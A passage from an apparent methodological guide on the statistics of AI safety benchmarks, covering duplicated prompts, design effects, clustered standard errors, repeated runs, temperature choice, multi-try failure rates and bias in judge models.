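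In other benchmarks, the repetition seems to be accidental. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every AdvBench prompt with every other, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of the prompts had a near-copy at 0.95 or higher, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at the same threshold.

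The number of distinct prompts depends on how one counts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT and removed duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.85, which left 360 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and 285 of StrongREJECT's 313. The AdvBench figure is much higher than 11% of 520, partly because a group of ten near-copies contains no unique prompt, but removing duplicates still leaves one. The two studies may also have used different measures of similarity.

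Clusters can also extend across benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT among several test sets that drew on AdvBench or HarmBench, so good scores on two of these sets are not fully independent evidence.

### The design effect

Precision depends on how alike the model's results are across items, and similar wording is only a sign that they may be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness as the covariance between the scores on two items in the same cluster, divided by the variance of one score. A value of 0 means that results in a cluster are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical.

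If a model with failure rate *f* fails one pass/fail item, its chance of failing another from the same cluster is *f* + ρ(1 − *f*). Model A fails 8% of items overall. With ρ = 0.3, failing one version of a template raises its chance of failing any other version to 35.6%.

To find the effect on the pass rate, let *v* be the variance of one score, *p*(1 − *p*), and let each cluster have *m* items. The number of passes in a cluster has a variance of *mv* from the items themselves, plus ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs:

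*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the clusters are independent, their variances add. Dividing by *n*² to get from the number of passes to the pass rate gives

variance of the pass rate = (*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Clustering among similar items multiplies the ordinary binomial variance of the pass rate by a factor called the design effect. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate.

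With ten items per template and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 500/3.7, or about 135. Standard errors grow by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.92. A's standard error rises from 1.21 to 2.33 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 87.4% to 96.6%.

Adding more versions of the same templates would hardly help. Twenty versions of each would double the benchmark to 1,000 items but lower A's standard error only from 2.33 to 2.22 points. Even with unlimited versions, the standard error would not fall below √(ρ*v*/50), or 2.1 points, because there would still be only 50 templates. Doubling the number of templates instead, with ten versions of each, would lower it to 1.65 points.

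The effective sample size is useful for standard errors, but Kaur warns against putting it into the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. If a model passes all 500 items, treating them as 135 independent ones raises the 95% upper bound on its failure rate from 0.60% to 2.2%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.3, this model gives a bound of 1.4%, so clustering still more than doubles the bound, but using the effective sample size overstates the increase.

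### The clustered standard error

An evaluator who knows which items belong together does not need to estimate ρ first. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which comes directly from the item-level results:

√[SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)].

SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two items (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and *s̄* is the average score. The sum includes every pair of different items in the same cluster, counted once in each order. A product is positive when both scores are on the same side of the average. For A, two failures contribute 0.92², or 0.85, while a pass and a failure contribute −0.07. Dividing by *n*² puts the sum on the same scale as SE².

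If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If a model often fails several items from the same template, the sum is large. The table shows how A's standard error depends on where its 40 failures fall among the 50 templates:

| A's 40 failures | Clustered standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 40 templates | 0.6 points | ±1.1 points |
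| Scattered as if items were independent | 1.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| Concentrated to the degree that ρ = 0.3 implies | 2.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| All ten versions of four templates | 3.8 points | ±7.5 points |

All four rows have a pass rate of 92%, so a reader can't tell them apart from the published score.

In 2024, Miller reported clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. The MGSM result implies a ρ of about 0.28, so 0.3 is a realistic value for a benchmark made of translations.

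### How strongly are safety items correlated?

Published intraclass correlations (ρ) for safety benchmarks are very hard to find. There seem to be none for prompts that share a source in AdvBench, HarmBench or AgentHarm, and Kaur notes that almost no safety disclosure reports either ρ or an effective sample size.

If we treat XSTest's ten prompt types as clusters, the outright refusals that Röttger and colleagues report for each type imply a correlation ρ of about 0.40 for GPT-4, 0.24 for Llama 2 with its original instructions, and 0.04 for the unguarded Mistral model. Röttger and colleagues deliberately varied the vocabulary and syntax within each type, but Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in XSTest and AdvBench as mostly very repetitive in structure. Even a low correlation matters in clusters of 25, where Kaur calculates that a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample to 29%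 of the items.

These values also show that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. GPT-4 refused far fewer prompts than Llama 2, but most of its refusals were on one type of prompt, so its results are more clustered.

Clustering may be weaker when failures are rare. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), which uses blood tests from a US health survey, the intraclass correlation of having a sodium result above a threshold fell from 0.113 at the 90th percentile to 0.036 at the 99th. If safety failures behave similarly, a ρ measured on a weak model will be too high for a strong one. But GPT-4's results on XSTest are a counterexample, and a model with a single blind spot could easily be another.

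Some researchers count duplicates instead of measuring correlation. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful detail models give in chemistry and biology. They found that 66 of their 200 questions formed only 28 groups, the largest with 12 near-copies, which left 162 effectively distinct questions. They concluded that intervals based on 200 independent questions are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

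That factor is probably too small if near-copies produce the same result. In a group of 12, one lucky result then counts 12 times in the average. For clusters of unequal size, *m* in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*, which is 2.43 here. With perfect correlation, the effective sample size is about 82 and the intervals are too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The figure of 162 is correct if every group has equal weight. Jin and colleagues also report scores weighted this way, which raises the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.5 did not answer from 23.0% to 28.4%.

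Even a published ρ can be misleading. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.896 and an effective sample size of about 130 for 5,180 industrial maintenance questions generated from 118 expert rules. With a correlation that high, models would get all or none of the questions right for most rules, but this happened in only 7.3% of cases. The paper's rule-level intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.22 and an effective sample size of roughly 500. The 0.896 may measure how reliable each rule's average score is, rather than how alike individual results are. With either estimate, treating the questions as independent greatly exaggerates the precision.

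### Testing the formula on real results

Miller's examples show that clustering can matter a great deal, but not whether an evaluator can predict its effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this by repeatedly drawing small evaluations from large sets of existing results.

The first set was GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths templates, each with many versions that differ in details such as the numbers. Qiu gave the problems to a small open maths model and drew evaluations of 100 problems, varying the number of templates but keeping the same mix of difficulty levels. Qiu used the model's score on the whole pool as the true value.

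| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the score varied more than three times as much as with 100, but the ordinary confidence intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide, so they missed the true score about half the time.

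To predict the increase, Qiu estimated ρ from 15 original questions and checked the prediction on templates derived from 85 others. The estimate was 0.74, for which the textbook formula gives a standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times as large with ten templates as with 100. The measured ratio on the held-out templates was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but each 100-template evaluation used a large share of those available, so different draws shared many templates and varied less than independent draws would. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49.

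The smaller factor, 2.77, is still the right one for widening an ordinary interval, because the ordinary standard error also ignores the limited supply. Widening the intervals by this factor raised coverage on the concentrated evaluations to at least 93%. It worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

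The second set was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and drew evaluations of 40 tasks each. Here ρ was typically only 0.034. Drawing all 40 tasks from two projects, rather than at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight projects was slightly more precise than choosing 40 at random, because it guaranteed a spread of projects.

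The difference between the two benchmarks makes sense because versions of one maths template require almost the same solution, while two bugs in the same software project may have little in common. Much of the correlation on SWE-bench came from some projects having harder tasks. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, ρ fell to 0.012.

AgentHarm's four versions of a task are probably more like maths templates than programming projects, but the ρ of 0.74 can't be applied to them directly. Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck from individual results and so raises ρ. A safety benchmark that collects one response per item would have a lower ρ even if its templates were just as repetitive.

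Results from earlier systems can be used to estimate ρ. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary almost as well as results from ten. A developer who has kept item-level safety results from previous models could do the same. But ρ varied widely between systems (from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90%), so it is worth recalculating once the new results are in.

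### Why resampling fails with few clusters

The last column of the table comes from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates instead of single items. This accounts for the resemblance among items from the same template, and it works well when there are many templates. But with ten templates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

The bootstrap estimates the variation between templates using only those in the sample. If there are only a few, they may happen to be similar or include no very hard ones, which can make the estimate too low. The estimate is also systematically low because resampling *k* clusters reproduces, on average, only (*k* − 1)/*k* of the true variance between clusters, a loss of 2% with 50 clusters and half with two. Qiu's ten templates were spread over three difficulty levels, with three or four in each, so the loss was between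 a quarter and a third.

On SWE-bench, coverage fell from 91% with eight projects to 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With only one project, every new sample consists of that project, so the interval has no width.

Miller's clustered standard error has the same weakness, since it also estimates the variation between clusters from those in the sample. Corrections exist for small numbers of clusters, but they too depend on the sampled clusters. Qiu instead takes ρ from other data and uses it to widen the ordinary interval, which gave about 94% coverage on SWE-bench even with one project. For a safety benchmark with only five or ten scenarios, earlier models' results on a wider range of scenarios would therefore be more useful than any resampling of the new model's results.

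### What a good fit does not prove

The design-effect formula can fit well even when items have no common source. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, a set of maths problems not built from templates. He grouped the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty, then drew all the problems from 12 cells at a time. Treating the cells as clusters gave a ρ of 0.40. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. Correcting for the clustering raised interval coverage from 58% to 95%.

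The score varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others, not because the problems in a cell were near-copies of one another. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage with no correction. The formula accounts for any grouping that explains differences in results, whatever the reason.

The same question arises with XSTest's ten types of safe prompt. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the safe prompts outright, with a binomial standard error of 1.5 points. If the ten types were a random sample of all the ways a harmless request can look dangerous, the clustered standard error would be about 5 points. But Röttger and colleagues chose the types on purpose. If new prompts would come from the same ten types in equal numbers, differences between types add no random error, and the standard error is only 1.2 points. The same data can give either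 clustered or within-type standard errors, so evaluators have to decide which new prompts they want to draw conclusions about.

When a claim is about a developer rather than a single model, the models can be the clusters. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models and estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 14.6 to 30.3 with clustering by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 with clustering by model. The wider interval is more appropriate for a claim about Anthropic's models in general, because the study included only four of them.

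Some benchmarks have no record of where their items came from. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real chatbot conversations, groups conversations by user where possible and otherwise by near-identical prompts (similarity of at least 0.95). Grouping by near-identical prompts is a reasonable fallback for safety benchmarks, but it misses prompts that express the same request in different words.

### Clusters in a paired comparison

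Multiplying the standard error of A's lead by 1.92 would usually be wrong. In a paired comparison, each item's score is the difference between the two models' results, so the standard error depends on how correlated these differences are. If a template is equally hard for A and B, its difficulty cancels out when we subtract.

Let *v*_A and *v*_B be the variances of the two models' scores, ρ_A and ρ_B their intraclass correlations, and *c* the covariance between A's result on one item and B's result on another item from the same template. If σ² is the variance of the difference on one item, the intraclass correlation of the differences is

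(ρ_A*v*_A + ρ_B*v*_B − 2*c*)/σ².

Suppose ρ is 0.3 for both models and they disagree on 10% of items. If the same templates are hard for both, the correlation of the differences is almost zero, and the paired standard error stays at 1.4 points. If their weak templates are unrelated, *c* is zero and the correlation of the differences is 0.49, higher than for either model alone, which raises the standard error to 3.3 points.

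More extreme cases are possible. All three rows of this table have 30 items that only A passes and 20 that only B passes:

| Where the disagreements fall | Standard error of A's lead | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cancel out within templates | 0.6 points | 0.9 to 3.1 points |
| Scattered as if items were independent | 1.4 points | −0.8 to 4.8 points |
| Whole templates: three favour A, two favour B | 4.5 points | −6.7 to 10.7 points |

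In the first row, 20 templates have one disagreement in each direction and 10 have a single item that favours A. Ignoring the templates would hide a significant difference. In the last row, the templates favour A by only three to two, which is not evidence that A is better.

Miller's formula extends to comparing two models by replacing each score with the difference between the models' scores. The sum then uses pairs of differences from the same cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), in which four models answered the same 120 prompts, makes the related point that using each prompt for every model improves comparisons between models. The usual design effect would therefore correct those comparisons in the wrong direction.

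Clustering can still weaken a paired result considerably. De Silva and colleagues got a p-value of 0.15 when they compared their top two models question by question, but 0.51 when they compared the models' average scores for each rule. Neither result is significant, but only the first looks like a hint of a real difference.

McNemar's test doesn't account for clusters, so it can produce too many false positives if disagreements come in whole templates. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, specifies one alternative for graded scores, the sign-flip test. This test adds up the differences within each template, then randomly reverses the signs of the templates' totals thousands of times. If the models are equally good, each total could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the p-value is the share of these reversals that produce a lead at least as large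 as the observed one. The protocol also accounts for clustering when planning the number of items. With 100 pairs of prompts, clustering raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations, equivalent to losing about a quarter of the pairs.

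## What happens when items differ in difficulty and answers vary from run to run?

Even when no two items resemble each other, some are harder than others, and a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. A's standard error of 1.2 points is still correct if A answered each item once and the claim concerns new prompts, even though the binomial model gives every item the same pass probability. That standard error is too large for a claim about these 500 items only. If A answers each item several times, putting all the answers into the usual formula gives the wrong standard error for both kinds of claim.

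### Different difficulty is not dependence

Two items are dependent when the result on one changes the chance of passing the other, as happens with versions of the same template. Items of very different difficulty can still be independent.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model passes item *i* on a single run. For the new-items target, the evaluator draws an item at random from the population and collects one answer, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The probability of a pass is *μ*, the average of *p*ᵢ over the whole population, so the score has variance *μ*(1 − *μ*) however widely the *p*ᵢ are spread. If the evaluator draws *n* items independently in this way, the number of passes is exactly binomial with parameters *n* and *μ*.

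For the fixed-set target, the items stay the same from one rerun to the next and only the answers vary. Item *i* then has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Let *p̄* be the average of the *p*ᵢ on the benchmark and *V* their variance. The average of *p*ᵢ² is *p̄*² + *V*, so the average variance of a score is

*W* = *p̄* − (*p̄*² + *V*) = *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − *V*.

The variance of the pass rate is *W*/*n*. The binomial formula gives *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*, which is too high by *V*/*n* unless all items are equally hard.

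Moving *V* to the other side splits the binomial variance into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = *V* + *W*.

*V* is the between-item variance, which comes from differences in difficulty. *W* is the within-item variance, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Ye describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its score is 50% on every run, so *W* is zero, but the binomial formula still gives a variance of ¼ per item.

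Four models with a true pass rate of 92% on the same 500 items can have very different splits. The standard errors are in percentage points, for one run:

| How the model fails | Between-item variance | Within-item variance | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails 40 items | 0.0736 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Fails 50 items four times in five | 0.0576 | 0.0160 | 0.57 | 1.21 |
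| Fails 200 items one time in five | 0.0096 | 0.0640 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Fails every item 8% of the time | 0 | 0.0736 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A single run can't distinguish these models, because it gives only a 1 or a 0 for each item, but repeated runs can. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues (published as NIST AI 800-3), gives an example from two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about tables than when judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their performance varied more from one question to another on the word problems.

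### Five runs and the pooling mistake

Suppose A is the model in the second row. It always passes 450 items and passes each of the other 50 one time in five. The evaluator runs the benchmark five times and collects 2,500 answers.

Averaging *K* answers to the same item divides the within-item variance by *K* and leaves the between-item variance as it was. The variance of the pass rate is therefore

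- *W*/(*nK*) for the fixed set
- (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n* for new items.

With *K* = 5, A's standard error is √(0.016/2,500), or 0.25 points, for the fixed set. For new items it is √((0.0576 + 0.0032)/500), or 1.10 points.

The binomial formula with *n* = 2,500 would be right if A had answered 2,500 different prompts once each. For A's pooled answers, it gives √(0.92 × 0.08/2,500), or 0.54 points, which is about twice the correct figure for the fixed set and half the correct figure for new items.

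For new items, the five answers to one prompt form a cluster, so the design effect explains the error. The correlation between two answers to the same item is *V*/(*V* + *W*), or 0.78 here. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.1. Its square root, 2.03, is the ratio of 1.10 to 0.54.

Zhou and colleagues found the same twofold errors when they gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. The median correlation between answers to the same problem was 0.74. With that correlation, the design effect predicts that pooled intervals will be too narrow by a factor of 1.99 for new problems, close to the measured factor of 2.05.

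The mistake is easy to avoid. For new items, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each item and calculating the ordinary standard error from those averages. For A, the calculation would use 500 averages instead of 2,500 ones and zeros. For the fixed set, the evaluator needs to estimate *W*. Zhou and colleagues calculate *K*/(*K* − 1) × *p̂*ᵢ(1 − *p̂*ᵢ) for each item, where *p̂*ᵢ is the share of runs in which the model passed item *i*, and average the results. Without the factor *K*/(*K* − 1), estimates from a few runs would understate the variation on average.

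These formulas cover the average pass rate. Other questions about a fixed benchmark are harder, such as what share of the items a model would pass at least half the time. Ye constructs intervals for such questions that have at least their nominal coverage for any number of items and runs and any mix of difficulties. In Ye's simulations, the usual bootstrap had less than nominal coverage in 41 of 135 settings. For claims about new items, the coverage guarantee made Ye's intervals about twice as wide as those of an existing approximate method.

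### How far extra runs help

Extra runs can reduce the fixed-set error as far as the evaluator likes. For new items, the standard error can't fall below √(*V*/*n*), which is 1.07 points for A:

| Runs per item | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.07 |

Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once *W*/*K* is much smaller than *V*. Repeated runs help more in his example than they do for A. His items' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, whereas the limit for A is 22%.

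The programming problems were closer to A. On average, models got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Even with five runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

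New items are usually the better purchase if they are cheap. Let an item cost *c*ᵢₜₑₘ to write and check, and an answer *c*ₐₙₛ to generate and judge. Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise result for a given budget comes from

*K* = √[(*W*/*V*) × (*c*ᵢₜₑₘ/*c*ₐₙₛ)]

runs per item. For A, *W*/*V* is 0.28. If an item costs as much as 100 answers, about five runs are best, while if items are free the evaluator should run each one once. The exact number matters little. In their data, using five runs when 16 would have been ideal widened the interval by only 1.3%.

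A few repeats are still worthwhile, because without them nobody can estimate *W*. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that repeating only some of the items can be enough. They wanted to estimate the average result of five planned runs on each of 880 programming tasks, using only 1,100 answers. They collected one answer for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random, then used the number of disagreements to put a limit on how far the unseen runs could differ. In 15 of 16 cases, the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 answers drawn at random from all the planned runs, by a median of 30.6%. If every task gave the same result on all five runs, one answer per task would produce the exact score, but the evaluator couldn't know that without repeats.

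Repeats can help much more when comparing two models. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share, but as Miller's derivation shows, it doesn't cancel the run-to-run variation in their answers, because that variation is independent between models. This variation, which repeats reduce, is then a larger part of the remaining error. Suppose B always passes the 450 easy items and always fails the 50 hard ones. A's expected lead is two points, and with one run, the paired standard error for new items is 0.63 points. Five runs of A reduce it to 0.37 points, about as much as nearly tripling the number of items would. The same five runs reduced the error on A's own pass rate by only 9%. This case is favourable because both models struggle with the same items. If they struggled with different items, the differences in difficulty would not cancel, and repeats would again achieve little.

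### How often models change their answers to harmful prompts

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed fixes a model's random choices. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often.

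A judge labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts had answers with different labels. Partial help accounts for much of this variation. When the labels were reduced to safe and unsafe, the average share of these prompts fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe.

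| Model | Prompts with mixed labels, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.4% |

These rates would rise with more runs, because a prompt counts as mixed if even one answer differs from the rest, so they can't be used as error bars. But these models did answer many harmful prompts safely on some runs and unsafely on others. On a benchmark where a model rarely fails, such prompts could account for most of the failures, as in the third row of the table of four models. Repeating each prompt would then help more than it did with the programming problems. Larsen tested no models above 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more or less consistent.

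Larsen recommends more samples per prompt as the temperature rises, because one answer often differs from the majority label. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. This is a good reason to take several samples when the verdict on an individual prompt matters, but not to replace a pass rate with majority votes. One answer per item already gives an unbiased estimate of the average pass rate, and voting measures a different quantity. For example, A and the model that fails 200 items one time in five both pass 92% of the time. With five votes per item, A would score about 90.6%, because it would lose most of the hard items that it sometimes passes, while the other model would score 97.7%.

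### Why a lower temperature measures something else

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove run-to-run variation, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

Suppose that at temperature 0 a model always gives the more likely verdict on each item. A would then fail all 50 hard items and score 90%, the same as B. The model that fails 200 items one time in five would score 100%, even though users at normal settings would still see its occasional failures. Real answers are many words long, so the most likely answer may not have the most likely verdict, but temperature 0 can still raise or lower the score.

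A lower temperature may not improve precision either. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature 0 turns every probability above one-half into 1 and every one below it into 0. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per item, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. Averaging many runs per item could reduce it toward 1/12 at the original temperature, but extra runs don't reduce it at temperature 0. When Miller spreads the probabilities between one-third and 1 instead, temperature 0 also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

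Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable answers either. In Larsen's tests, Llama gave exactly the same text on all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic. Some of the mixed labels came from the judge, which labelled five identical answers inconsistently for at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 mixed prompts at temperature 0.

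The right temperature for a test is the one people will use. Larsen suggests lower temperatures for safety-critical products, and a developer who follows that advice should test at the lower setting too. On some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can remove the run-to-run variation without changing the temperature. If the model answers without reasoning first, they can use the probability it gives to the correct option as the score. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance by two-thirds, as much as unlimited runs would.

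### Prompts, responses and repeated tries

Anthropic's 2023 figures for Claude 2 show four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. These give only a range for the failure rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. According to Kaur, the documentation adds that one of the four prompts drew harmful responses in about half of its samples. If that means two or three of the five, the range narrows to between 5 and 18 responses, or 0.30% to 1.10%.

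The same model could therefore have a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt and 0.3% per response. A laboratory that sampled one response per prompt would expect between one and four flagged prompts, and might conclude that its model was safer than Claude 2 when the two were equally safe. To prevent this, a report needs to state whether the count is of prompts or responses, how many responses each prompt received, and how many of those responses the judge flagged.

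Failing at least once in *k* tries is a different quantity from the failure rate on a single try. If a model fails item *i* with probability *f*ᵢ, it fails at least once in *k* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *f*ᵢ)ᵏ. The four models with a 92% pass rate have the same single-try failure rate, but the share of items they fail at least once soon diverges:

| How the model fails | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
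|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails 40 items | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Fails 50 items four times in five | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Fails 200 items one time in five | 8% | 27% | 40% |
| Fails every item 8% of the time | 8% | 34% | 81% |

For any mix of difficulties with an average failure rate *f*, the share lies between *f* and 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ, the values in the first and last rows. The single-try rate describes how often an ordinary request goes wrong. The *k*-try rate matters if an attacker can keep asking. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 20 tries for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. For half of those 454, an attacker would need no more than about two tries on average.

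A few runs of an item are weak evidence about what would happen over many more tries. An item that a model passes five times in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%, which would make at least one failure in 500 tries almost certain. Ye shows that when the number of tries, *k*, is far larger than the number of runs, the data put a useful lower limit on the share of items with at least one failure in *k* tries, but the upper limit is close to 100% if some items had no failures in the observed runs.

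### Choosing between the two targets

The fixed-set error suits a developer who reruns the same 500 prompts after every update, or a regulator who names specific requests that a model must refuse. In these cases, running each item several times is worthwhile because it reduces all of the error.

Most claims about safety need the new-items error. An evaluator with only one run per item can use the binomial formula for both targets, since it is correct for new items and conservative for the fixed set. With more runs per item, the two errors need separate calculations, and the evaluator has to choose between them. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

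Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 leading models, it gave narrower intervals for new questions than simple averages did. It requires more assumptions about the data, but an evaluator can check some of them. It can also expose badly designed questions.

Whether A's lead over B counts as significant can depend on whether the evaluator is asking about this benchmark or about new prompts. If both models always repeat their answers, a 30-to-20 split in A's favour will recur on every rerun of the benchmark, but the p-value for a difference on new prompts will stay at 0.20 however many times the evaluator reruns it.

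## Which errors remain however many items are added?

Adding items reduces sampling error and averages out run-to-run variation in a model's answers, but it does not reduce systematic error, which shifts the score in the same direction every time the test is run.

If a measured gap has a standard error *s* and a systematic error *b*, its typical total error is √(*s*² + *b*²). On 500 items, the unpaired standard error of A's lead is 1.8 points, and a systematic error of two points would raise the total to 2.7. With 50,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the total is still 2.0. Confidence intervals usually reflect only *s*, so as the benchmark grows they narrow around a value that is off by *b*.

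### How judge errors change a failure rate

A judge can miss an unsafe response or wrongly flag a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If a model's true failure rate is *f*, then

observed failure rate = sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*).

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 4.7% of responses from a model that truly fails 2% of items (0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%), and 6.5% from a model that truly fails 4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, and the better model appears to fail only about a quarter less often, when it actually fails half as often. Of the responses flagged for the better model, 62% are safe.

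Rearranging the formula gives

observed failure rate = (1 − specificity) + *J* × *f*,

where *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows, a judge with the same error rates on two models multiplies the true gap between them by *J*, which is 0.87 here. The false alarms also add variance, so detecting the difference between 2% and 4% with 80% power takes about 2,740 items per model instead of 1,140.

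Adding items can make up for random labeling errors, because the better model still comes out ahead on average. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a multi-country safety benchmark, included 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped labels at rates based on the judge's observed disagreements. The model rankings hardly changed, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper acknowledges that these results do not rule out systematic bias.

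### When a judge treats two models differently

Suppose A and B both truly fail 5.7% of items. The judge catches 90% of each model's failures and wrongly flags 3% of A's safe responses, but 5.1% of B's because of how B phrases them. The expected observed failure rates are then 8% and 10%, the scores in the running example. This false difference would be significant in an unpaired test about 20% of the time with 500 items per model and 94% with 5,000.

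False alarms matter so much because most responses are safe. For a model that fails 8% of the time, two extra points of false alarms raise the observed failure rate by 1.8 points. The share of failures the judge catches would have to change by 23 points to move the rate as much. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found a change that large after using a language model to rewrite responses in other styles, which had almost no effect on human verdicts. The HarmBench judge missed 24 percentage points more of the unsafe responses when they were rewritten as stories, while bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

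A response's tone can also bias the model judging it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently more robust.

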